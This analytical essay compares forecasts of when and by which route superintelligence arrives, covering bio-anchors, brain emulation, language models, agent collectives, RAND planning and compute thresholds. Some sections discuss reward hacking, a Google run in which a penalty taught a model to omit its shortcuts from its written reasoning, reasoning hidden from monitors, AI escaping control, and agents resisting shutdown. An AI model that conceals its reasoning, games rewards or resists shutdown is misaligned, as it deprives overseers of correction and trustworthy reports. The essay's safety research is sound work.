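Yudkowsky mainly objects that nobody will build AGI the way Cotra's model assumes. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects it to come by "some route that you don't know how to take", perhaps with major components that are not neural networks. Cotra's parameter counts and horizons would then describe a different system from the one that was built.

He compares computing with electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that evolution and human designers use resources so differently that knowing how much one of them used doesn't help us estimate how much the other will need.

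Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report did not assume that deep learning would produce transformative AI. Cotra had discussed other possible routes and argued that once developers can afford the route whose cost she estimated, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. In his Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to limit the range of dates, although he agrees with most of the specific criticisms of it that he has heard.

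He also answered the comparison with watts, saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, if systems with an insect's power consumption had started to show insect-like abilities, and if no better measure were available. He thought computing came much closer to meeting those conditions. On evolution, he claimed only that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. Engineers may work in a completely different way and still need no more computing than evolution did.

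This reply answers the charge that Cotra had mistaken one route for the only one, but it does not establish that her route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that scaling up GPT would be enough, while Karnofsky thought that something not too different from it was a strong contender, especially with decades of further research.

### When the date is an upper bound

The arrival date is the earliest date at which any route succeeds, so it cannot be later than the date of the costed route:

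Arrival date = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) ≤ T(costed route)

This holds however little anyone knows about the other routes. But T has to be the date when the costed route succeeds, and the model calculates when somebody could afford to try it. The two dates are close only if the route works at the estimated cost, the money and hardware keep growing as expected, developers have training data and everything else they need, and somebody chooses to try.

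Doubt about any of these conditions weakens the bound. Suppose the costed route has a 70 per cent chance of working, and if it works, there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody completes it by 2060. The chance of arrival by 2060 is at least 56 per cent, even if every other route fails. If the route has only a 50 per cent chance of working, that minimum falls to 40 per cent, and 2060 is no longer an upper bound on the median arrival date.

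Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about near dates and too pessimistic about distant ones. Developers who could suddenly afford the computing in 2025 might still lack the data, or have to spend years testing the system and satisfying regulators. By 2075 somebody would probably have found a different route. She could not tell which effect was larger overall, so she treated the result as a central estimate. Some of her technical advisers thought it understated the chance of early arrival.

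A forecaster who wants a safer upper bound can assume a route that needs more computation. Cotra was 90 per cent confident that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough for transformative AI. Karnofsky noted that even this anchor gave about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. But that is a very loose limit, and a tighter one requires stronger assumptions about how the AI will work.

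Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that even the evolution anchor is not clearly an upper limit and could be too low by many orders of magnitude. The anchor counts the computing that animals' nervous systems did, but evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, which researchers would have to simulate. Cotra expected running the environment to take much less computing than running the model. That is reasonable for training on text or simple games, but less certain for a world rich enough to produce intelligence from scratch.

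### How the growth rates turned out

Davidson published a revised model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans for the next few years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the model on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses Crox's results to work out what went wrong.

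Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they left out the lengthening of training runs, which also increased the computing used for each model. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to make the same computing about 1.3 times as effective each year. Epoch AI's estimate was 3 times. In total, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 they had assumed.

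GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so the medium-horizon network needs nearly twelve orders of magnitude more. The time needed to gain exactly twelve depends on the annual growth factor g:

Years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

At 3.6 times a year this comes to 21.6 years, and at 10.7 times a year to 11.7. Correcting the inputs separately shows how much each error mattered:

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
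|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Only training compute corrected | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Counting from the start of 2020, the assumed rate reaches the target in 2041 and the corrected rate in 2031. The 2041 date is earlier than Cotra's median partly because it uses a single rate, while she expected growth to be faster than that before 2025 and slower afterwards, as spending approached its ceiling. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model, the result was AGI in 2030.

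Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the computing needed had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a simple test but could not yet do so for a transformative task. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it explains less than a third of the error, since even a 16-month halving time implies that efficiency grows only 1.7 times a year. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was by then an easy task with little left to improve, and that algorithms advance much faster on tasks at the frontier.

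Cotra had warned readers in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of the inputs were not well pinned down, and she wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made a similar point about hardware prices and spending. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges.

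A range for the growth rate would have mattered a great deal, because an error in that rate accumulates every year. Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution covering more than twenty orders of magnitude, but each factor of ten moves the date by less than two years at the assumed growth rate. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as the median that Alexander regarded as current in 2026.

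The corrected rate may not last either, because it includes rapid growth in spending, which has to slow down before AI companies run out of money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's computing and the time horizons of its models have both grown roughly exponentially. If computing grows as slowly as the paper projects, AI will reach a one-month time horizon seven years later than if the trend continued. In the twelve-orders calculation, a return to growth of 3.6 times a year from the beginning of 2027 would delay the date from 2031 to 2035.

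Crox's comparison also tests only half of the model, because it shows how fast effective compute has grown but not how much of it transformative AI requires. Alexander argues that METR's time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds without having become transformative. But he conflates the length of task that a trained model can complete, which METR measures, with the amount of experience in each training example, which is Cotra's horizon. A model that learns mostly from short examples may still manage long tasks, which is one of the possible reasons Cotra gave why a short horizon might be enough.

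Alexander also finds that keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the median estimate, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He does not claim to know whether this is a sign that averaging several plausible guesses works or just luck.

### Yudkowsky's either-or argument

Alexander thinks Cotra was broadly right about the route. AI has improved since 2020 through larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, within the paradigm she costed. The most important change in methods came in about 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computing while working on an answer. Alexander does not count this as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. The evidence has also gone against Yudkowsky's suspicion that scaling would stall soon after GPT-3, although today's systems are not simply larger copies of GPT-3.

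But Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than the model's median, and forecasts have since moved towards his, though AGI has not arrived. In Alexander's reconstruction, Yudkowsky argued that deep learning would either succeed quickly or be slow enough to give researchers time to find something better, and that in both cases AGI would probably arrive before the 2050s. So far the first possibility looks more likely.

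Yudkowsky's argument has the same structure as Cotra's upper bound, because both start from the fact that an unknown route can only bring the date forward. Cotra let the other routes offset possible delays and kept 2052 as a central estimate, while Yudkowsky thought they made a date that late unlikely. Events since 2020 do not settle which of them judged the unknown routes better, because forecasts have moved earlier in response to faster progress on the known route.

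Yudkowsky's three-factor argument fits the error better. He said nobody knew how to measure one of the factors, growth in knowledge, and Cotra tried to measure it by estimating algorithmic progress. Epoch AI has since produced a better estimate, but only by observing five more years of progress in the paradigm that Cotra's model assumed.

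## The case that the route changes the danger

A route nobody has thought of can only bring the arrival date forward, which is why the cost of one known route puts a rough limit on the wait. Danger has no such limit, because an unexpected route might be safer or more dangerous than the one forecasters had in mind. If qᵢ is the chance that route i comes first and rᵢ is the chance that it then ends in catastrophe, the total risk is:

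Risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Suppose two routes to superintelligence could each succeed in about 2040, one with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other with a 40 per cent chance. Finding out which would come first would not change the forecast date, but it would change the estimated risk.

### How much the builders must understand

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) prefers routes that force people to understand what they are building. He would rather programmers worked out intelligence mathematically from first principles than borrowed tricks from the brain, because they might then be able to prove how the system would behave as it grew more intelligent. Borrowing from the brain requires less understanding, and so do brute-force methods such as evolving programs by random variation and selection.

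Bostrom's most extreme example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that would be superintelligent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. He thinks it would destroy the world. AIXI is a product of mathematical theory, so a system can evidently be well understood and still be dangerous. But understanding a system gives its builders a chance to notice the danger before they switch it on.

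The same concern makes Bostrom wary of faster computers. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's reading guide to chapter 14 of his book, he thinks faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to work on the control problem, and would let brute force replace insight.

Faster hardware progress would also make a hardware overhang more likely. When computers improve quickly, programmers have less time to exploit each generation, so the first method that works will probably start on machines more powerful than it needs. The new AI could use the surplus to improve or copy itself immediately. People would have less time to respond, and an AI trying to escape human control would need fewer processors. Small projects could also compete with large ones, though Bostrom thinks large projects would probably be more careful.

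Bostrom sees some advantages in speed. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one agency will make the world's most important decisions, which could prevent later conflicts. Superintelligence could also remove other threats to humanity, so an early arrival might be safer if those threats are large. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements Grace summarises, thinks Bostrom may underestimate those threats. Nobody has seen signs of another civilisation among roughly 10^22 stars, so something must usually prevent civilisations from spreading through space. A superintelligence that took over and spread would be just as visible, which suggests that the obstacle is something else and may come before AI. One reader replied that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

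Bostrom concludes that faster hardware is probably bad on balance if future generations count as much as people alive today. People who care mainly about the present generation have more reason to hurry, because most people alive today will die within a century unless new technology prevents it.

Today's leading AI systems rely heavily on computing power. Developers can describe how they train a large neural network but can explain only part of how the finished network works. By Bostrom's standard, this is one of the less desirable routes to superintelligence, regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

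### Whether brain emulation would be safer

Bostrom examines three possible advantages of brain emulation and doubts each, though emulation seems to avoid some of these dangers because it starts from a mind people already know.

People have long experience of what human minds can do, so a brain emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than those of a new kind of AI. But that experience covers only unmodified minds, and nobody knows how an emulation would respond to changes meant to make it smarter. Careful programmers might also be able to design an AI whose development was easier to predict than an emulation's.

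An emulation might also inherit human motives. But copying those motives could require a more accurate scan than producing a useful worker, so developers might stop at a copy that does its job well but has lost some of the original's compassion. Even a perfect copy would have human faults. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict how a decent person would behave after becoming superhumanly intelligent and getting the chance to take over the world.

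Finally, emulation might lead to a slower takeoff. Emulations would use computers less efficiently than AI could, leaving less spare hardware, and they might surpass people mainly in speed and numbers rather than in quality of thought. Bostrom is unsure whether these differences would slow the takeoff, or whether a slower one would be better, since several competing powers might then share control.

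In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace also doubts that the transition would be slower at all, because she sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. In Sandberg's model, for example, emulation could suddenly begin to work if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met.

### Spillover and the second transition

Someone sure that brain emulation is the safest route could still do harm by funding it. Engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, but they would collect a lot of data about it. Others might use that data to build brain-inspired AI first, and that AI would not have human motives by default. AI researchers have borrowed this way before, basing artificial neurons on studies of the brain and drawing on behaviourist psychology for reinforcement learning. Bostrom thought that work on emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before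 it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a mind.

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad. It adds that a research programme that makes progress is more likely to end up in that range. Researchers had not reached a consensus on this concern, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023).

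Even a successful emulation would leave another dangerous transition ahead. AI can eventually become more powerful than any copied brain, so Bostrom expects that somebody would still develop it. If e is the risk from emulation and a′ is the risk from AI that arrives afterwards, then:

Risk if emulation comes first = e + (1 − e) × a′

The risk from AI might be much lower if emulations built it than if ordinary people did. Emulations would be closer to the AI in speed, so they would be better able to control it. The group that built the emulations could also use its lead over rivals to prepare. Bostrom imagines emulations that run 100,000 times as fast as a brain and have six months before a rival catches up, which would give them 50,000 years of their own time to work on the control problem.

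Suppose that the risk from AI is 30 per cent if it comes first (a), and that the risk from emulation itself is 10 per cent (e). Emulation first is safer only if the risk from AI afterwards (a′) is below about 22 per cent. If a′ is 15 per cent, the total risk is 23.5 per cent. But a push for emulation might fail and produce brain-inspired AI instead, with a risk of, say, 40 per cent. The push then lowers the total risk only if it is at least 61 per cent likely to succeed. If a′ is 20 per cent, that threshold rises to 83 per cent, and if a′ is 23 per cent, the push increases the total risk even if it is certain to succeed.

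These figures are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones, and a small change in one of them reverses the advice. Grace's guide warns readers to "beware of brittle arguments" because the chapter relies on so many detailed lines of reasoning. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom stops short of a strong conclusion about emulation. Bostrom thought a push for it most attractive to someone who:

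- is very pessimistic about people controlling AI;
- is not too worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition or several powers sharing control;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

The timing condition now looks hard to meet, because Sandberg's median date for emulation is decades later than recent forecasts for AI that can automate all white-collar work. Foresight Institute reported that shorter AI timelines had led some people to consider whether they could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive before AI of this kind.

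### Eth's ranking of three routes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, weighs the same transitions and ranks emulation as the safest route, followed by AI built from scratch and then brain-inspired AI.

He draws the relationship between a design's similarity to the brain and its safety as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a brain, it becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen values, so safety falls. When the design gets close to a full copy, it begins to inherit compassion and other human values, and safety rises above where it started.

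Eth thinks that people who build AI from scratch would have to work out how to specify values such as fairness, whereas an emulation would already contain them. A brain can tolerate small errors, and psychologists would have some idea how to screen a copied one for antisocial tendencies. He also argues that the first emulations would be unlikely to take over, since none of the seven billion people already alive had managed to. This last argument is weak because emulations, unlike people, could copy themselves, and Hanson estimates that they might generally think a thousand times faster than people do.

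Eth and Bostrom disagree mainly about how much emulations would reduce the risk from later AI. Eth expects people to choose intelligent and ethical people to copy, at least at first, and thinks that if a team of their emulations could not build AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, likewise treats emulation as a possible aid to building safe AI rather than a stable end point.

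But Eth also considers the future Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, in which market competition selects the most profitable emulations. These emulations might be more patient than people and make fewer mistakes, but their employers might neglect AI safety to stay ahead of rivals. Emulation would then take place under different social conditions, even if the technology were the same.

The lower part of Eth's ranking is hard to apply to current AI. He treats AI built from scratch as an extension of machine learning and considers it safer than brain-inspired AI because it is less messy. But large neural networks are messy too, and their designers took the basic idea from the brain, so these networks may be less safe than his ranking of AI built from scratch implies.

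Eth proposes developing nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record what happens inside cells in a living brain. He thinks emulation probably requires them and brain-inspired AI may not, so better probes would make emulation more likely to come first. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that automated scanning of preserved brains, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, might be enough for emulation, which would remove much of the case for the probes.

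### Vinge's doubts about amplification

Eth counts traits inherited from humans as a safeguard, but Vinge feared them. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would offer "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", because people would take part in the change themselves, but he could not conclude that it would. He thought that raising the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly. A mind designed from scratch, he thought, might be much more benign than one descended from animals that fought with fangs and claws.

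A reader of Grace's guide had a similar worry about emulation and pointed to elephants, which are intelligent but do not hunt. Another reader replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

Vinge's doubts show that amplification has its own dangers, but he did not compare them with the dangers of AI. He was certain only that people should consider the amplification projects he proposed, because those projects might provide more options.

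Bostrom is more favourable than Vinge to enhancing people biologically, because in his scenario the enhanced people build the superintelligence, while in Vinge's they may become it. Bostrom admits that cleverer researchers would bring machine intelligence sooner. But he argues in his book that the control problem depends unusually heavily on insight and foresight, so enhancement would help more with solving it than with building the machines. He is willing to accept an earlier date in exchange for more competent builders. Vinge's worry about an elite still applies if only a few people receive the enhancement.

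### Language models and readable reasoning

Different kinds of AI also need different safety methods. Refining language models by reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

Many of these systems write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, so a person or another AI can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A brain produces no comparable record, so an emulation of one would not automatically write down its thoughts as it had them, though people could question it and study its activity.

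Google has measured how training can damage this safeguard. In one small run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
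| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would have been 126 by the end. Those mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving.

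In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although Google's test was small. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

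A design change can weaken the safeguard too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique in which a network passes its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. This lets the network do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models nobody can monitor, and in 2025 he helped write a paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models. Astra is still a large neural network, so even a forecaster who correctly predicts that the current paradigm will lead to superintelligence does not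 know whether people will be able to read the resulting system's reasoning.

### Brain-like agents

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that superintelligence will probably come from a brain-like learning system rather than a language model. Language models get much of their ability and their human-like behaviour by imitating people. A brain-like agent would learn mainly from its own experience, guided by a reward function. It could become very capable without acquiring any concern for people.

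Byrnes traces human kindness partly to innate social drives. Designers would therefore have to discover how those drives work, or invent a substitute, and build the result into the reward function. Training the agent on examples of good conduct would not be enough if the agent treated them only as information about how people behave.

The contrast with language models is a matter of degree, because developers also train language models with rewards. The more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the weaker imitation of people becomes as a reason to expect human-like motives. The shortcuts in Google's experiment are a mild example of a hazard that Byrnes expects to be much worse in brain-like agents.

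### Collectives of agents

Testing one AI system before release might also miss the danger. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a "patchwork AGI" made up of many AI agents that each fall short of general intelligence. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent might search for market news, another extract figures from company filings and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. A network that could do this across enough fields would collectively have general intelligence. It might develop gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator.

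Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. Training each agent to behave well would not necessarily stop a group from colluding or failing to coordinate, and with so many agents, it could be hard to tell who was responsible for any harm. There may also be no clear moment when a network of agents becomes an AGI, so they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for tightly connected clusters that persist.

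Their proposed defence has four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would keep agents away from the open internet, and a person would check their outputs before they affected the outside world. If each layer missed one harmful event in ten and the layers failed independently, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if one kind of event could always get past every layer, adding more layers would not help. Agents that are copies of the same model might well share such a weakness.

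The monitoring is not ready either. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of AI agents, acknowledges that its design has no way to detect an emerging collective AGI. The design monitors individual agents and pairs of agents, but not how larger groups form across the network.

### Arguments meant to hold for any route

Some arguments about the danger of superintelligence do not mention how anyone builds it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, including staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming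 more intelligent and acquiring resources. The agent that counts grass has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not keep counting if they did.

These arguments are the strongest reason to think that the danger does not depend on the route. They apply to any system that pursues goals, whether it is an emulation, a collective or a language model. But the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals a particular method is likely to produce. Copying a kind person's brain and rewarding a network for high scores could both produce dangerous goals, but there is no reason to expect them to do so equally often.

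Whether the condition about pursuing goals is met can also depend on the route. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists several reasons people expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed. One is that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, which would be true on any route. Another is that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it to, and whether it does depends on the training method.

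The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as a country can seek power without wiping out its rivals. They also cite Gallow, who found that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we assume we know nothing about an AI's goals. If that is right, defenders of those arguments need some idea of which goals are likely, and the route to superintelligence is one of the main sources of evidence about those goals.

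| Claim about danger | What it depends on | Does it hold on every route? |
|---|---|---|
| High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | Intelligence and goals being separable | Yes |
| The system will have reasons to gain resources and resist changes to its goals | Whether it strongly pursues goals that make these useful | Only where that condition holds |
| Competition will tempt developers to neglect safety | Rivals, and safety measures that cost time or money | Largely |
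| The system's goals will probably be far from human ones | Whether they come from imitation, rewards or a copied brain | No |
| Overseers can read the system's reasoning | A design that reasons in ordinary words | No |
| Tests of a single system will reveal dangerous abilities | One system having those abilities by itself | No |
| People will have little time to respond | Spare hardware and the speed of improvement | No |

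Competition affects more routes than most technical hazards do. Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it less capable, so competitors would favour versions without them. Hanson's emulations face similar market pressure. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* raises the same problem for collectives, where safety certification could make an agent slower and more expensive than less regulated ones. The pressure would be weaker on a route where the safest design was also the cheapest, but nobody has shown that such a route exists.

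## Planning before the route is known

Some preparations for superintelligence take years, so a government that waits to learn the route may start them too late. Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore advise policymakers to focus less on when AGI will arrive and more on preparing for a range of futures. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

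### RAND's planning framework

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different paradigm, because none of them relies on a particular design. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is not.

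The framework also gives different policies different triggers. Security measures should follow demonstrations of dangerous ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is on the market. Support for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but governments would have to set up the programmes years earlier.

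Recent changes in forecasts show why steady funding might be better. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's group then forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research entirely in 2027. The two milestones are not quite the same, but a government that had tied its research budget to these dates might have revised it twice in about a year.

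Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make planners revise any assumption of a long timeline. The first is AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. At its latest rate of growth, METR's time horizon would reach two working weeks in about May 2027. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because AI companies hold the data and have commercial reasons not to share it.

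The RAND researchers recommend explicit triggers for reassessment but warn against treating them as trip wires that set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without dramatic changes in policy, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the framework because officials who have not agreed what to do when AI passes a threshold may do nothing.

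Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and the researchers who checked it missed at least one outdated finding. The text cites Armstrong and Sotala's original comparison of experts with non-experts as evidence that predictions about AI are unreliable, but it leaves out Grace's correction. The mistake does not undermine the planning advice, because the corrected data do not show that any group's predictions were accurate.

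### How much weight to give short timelines

The usual argument for planning around an early arrival is that preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the money spent in the 2020s will still have bought expertise and monitoring that governments can use.

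Sarma and colleagues give the opposing case too. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and hamper AI that defends against attacks. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions a rule prevented. Taken to an extreme, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any amount of spending, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Forecasts of early arrival can also attract money and talent to AI, which may make superintelligence arrive sooner.

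RAND proposes looking for actions that are useful whether the timeline is short or long. A team of evaluators would be useful in both cases, but a rule could prevent a disaster on a short timeline and do a lot of economic damage on a long one. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a rule still has to judge how likely each timeline is.

A measure that would help on every route may still take too long to set up. The RAND researchers accept that many of their preparations may not be ready if human-level AI arrives before 2030. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that view, most non-technical safety work is too slow to help, and people should spend the next 6 to 12 months pressing AI companies and California's government for a pause or a drastic slowdown. Anyone who follows Yudkowsky's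 rule of expecting no more than two years' warning has a similar reason to prefer measures that work quickly.

However, expecting AGI soon does not determine which policy to adopt. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world, which would give them time to adjust after it arrives.

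*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people cannot leave all the preparation until the intelligence explosion begins, even if AI will be much better at it by then. Some agreements, such as ones to share power, may be possible only beforehand. Decisions could also come too fast for human institutions. In the paper's example, if the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

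Some of its proposals depend on the route more than others. Early legal work on the rights of digital minds would be useful whether those minds were AI systems or brain emulations. Spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries would matter much less if superintelligence came from biological enhancement.

### What it is worth to know the route

An invented example shows when a planner should pay to find out the route. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence will come by a route that needs an enormous amount of computing. The planner can afford one of two policies:

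| Policy | Value on the compute-intensive route | Value on any other route | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight based on computing | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Broad capacity to evaluate systems | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A planner who has to choose now should choose oversight based on computing, for an expected value of 7. A planner who could learn the route first would choose that policy on the compute-intensive route and broad evaluation on any other:

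0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Knowing the route is therefore worth 8.8 − 7 = 1.8, minus any loss from waiting to learn it. If waiting reduces the value of both policies by more than about a fifth, the planner does better by acting immediately. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, waiting two years yields 7.1, but waiting three yields 6.4. Waiting is far worse if people recognise the compute-intensive route only when it is too late to set up any oversight, because the planner then gets nothing in 70 per cent of cases.

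Real evidence about the route will also be imperfect. If a test is correct 80 per cent of the time for either kind of route, using it raises the expected value from 7 to 7.9, about half the gain from certain knowledge.

Knowledge is worth most when the choice is close:

| Chance of the compute-intensive route | Choosing now | Choosing after learning the route | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
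| 30% | 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 7 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |

Now suppose that broad evaluation capacity is worth 11 on every route. The planner would choose it whatever the route turned out to be, so knowing the route is worth nothing.

This result applies only if one policy is the best on every route. In the first example, broad evaluation is useful on every route, but knowing the route is still worth 1.8. RAND's researchers argue that their recommended investments are useful in every scenario, which is a good reason to make some of them now, but other investments might be better if the route were known. A cautious planner might still choose broad evaluation in the first example, giving up 1 point of expected value to avoid a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing.

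The planner may be able to act now and still learn which route is real. Suppose the planner starts oversight based on computing now and switches to broad evaluation if another route proves real, losing 2 points for starting it late. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which is better than waiting unless waiting loses less than 0.6 points. A policy that can be changed with little loss is therefore valuable when the route is uncertain, and this is the best argument for RAND's emphasis on flexibility.

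### Thresholds in training compute

Several laws use the amount of computing that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires their largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

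The state rules may not last. A bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects to another proposed threshold, of 10^25 FLOP. He puts leading models at about 10^27 and warns that such a low threshold would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

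Such a threshold works best if dangerous systems need more training compute than harmless ones. That is broadly true within the current paradigm, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate every year. Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress implies that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in 2.1 years. At that rate, developers could use 10^25 FLOP to match today's 10^26 FLOP models by about the start of 2029. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. As computing gets cheaper, it also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

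A new paradigm could make the thresholds ineffective. An AI that learnt as efficiently as a person would need only a tenth of the computing in the EU's threshold and a hundredth of that in California's, based on Cotra's estimate of how much computing a brain does by adulthood. A collective of small models could also escape the thresholds, because the laws apply to the training of individual models. An emulation might need no training run, because it gets its abilities from a scanned brain.

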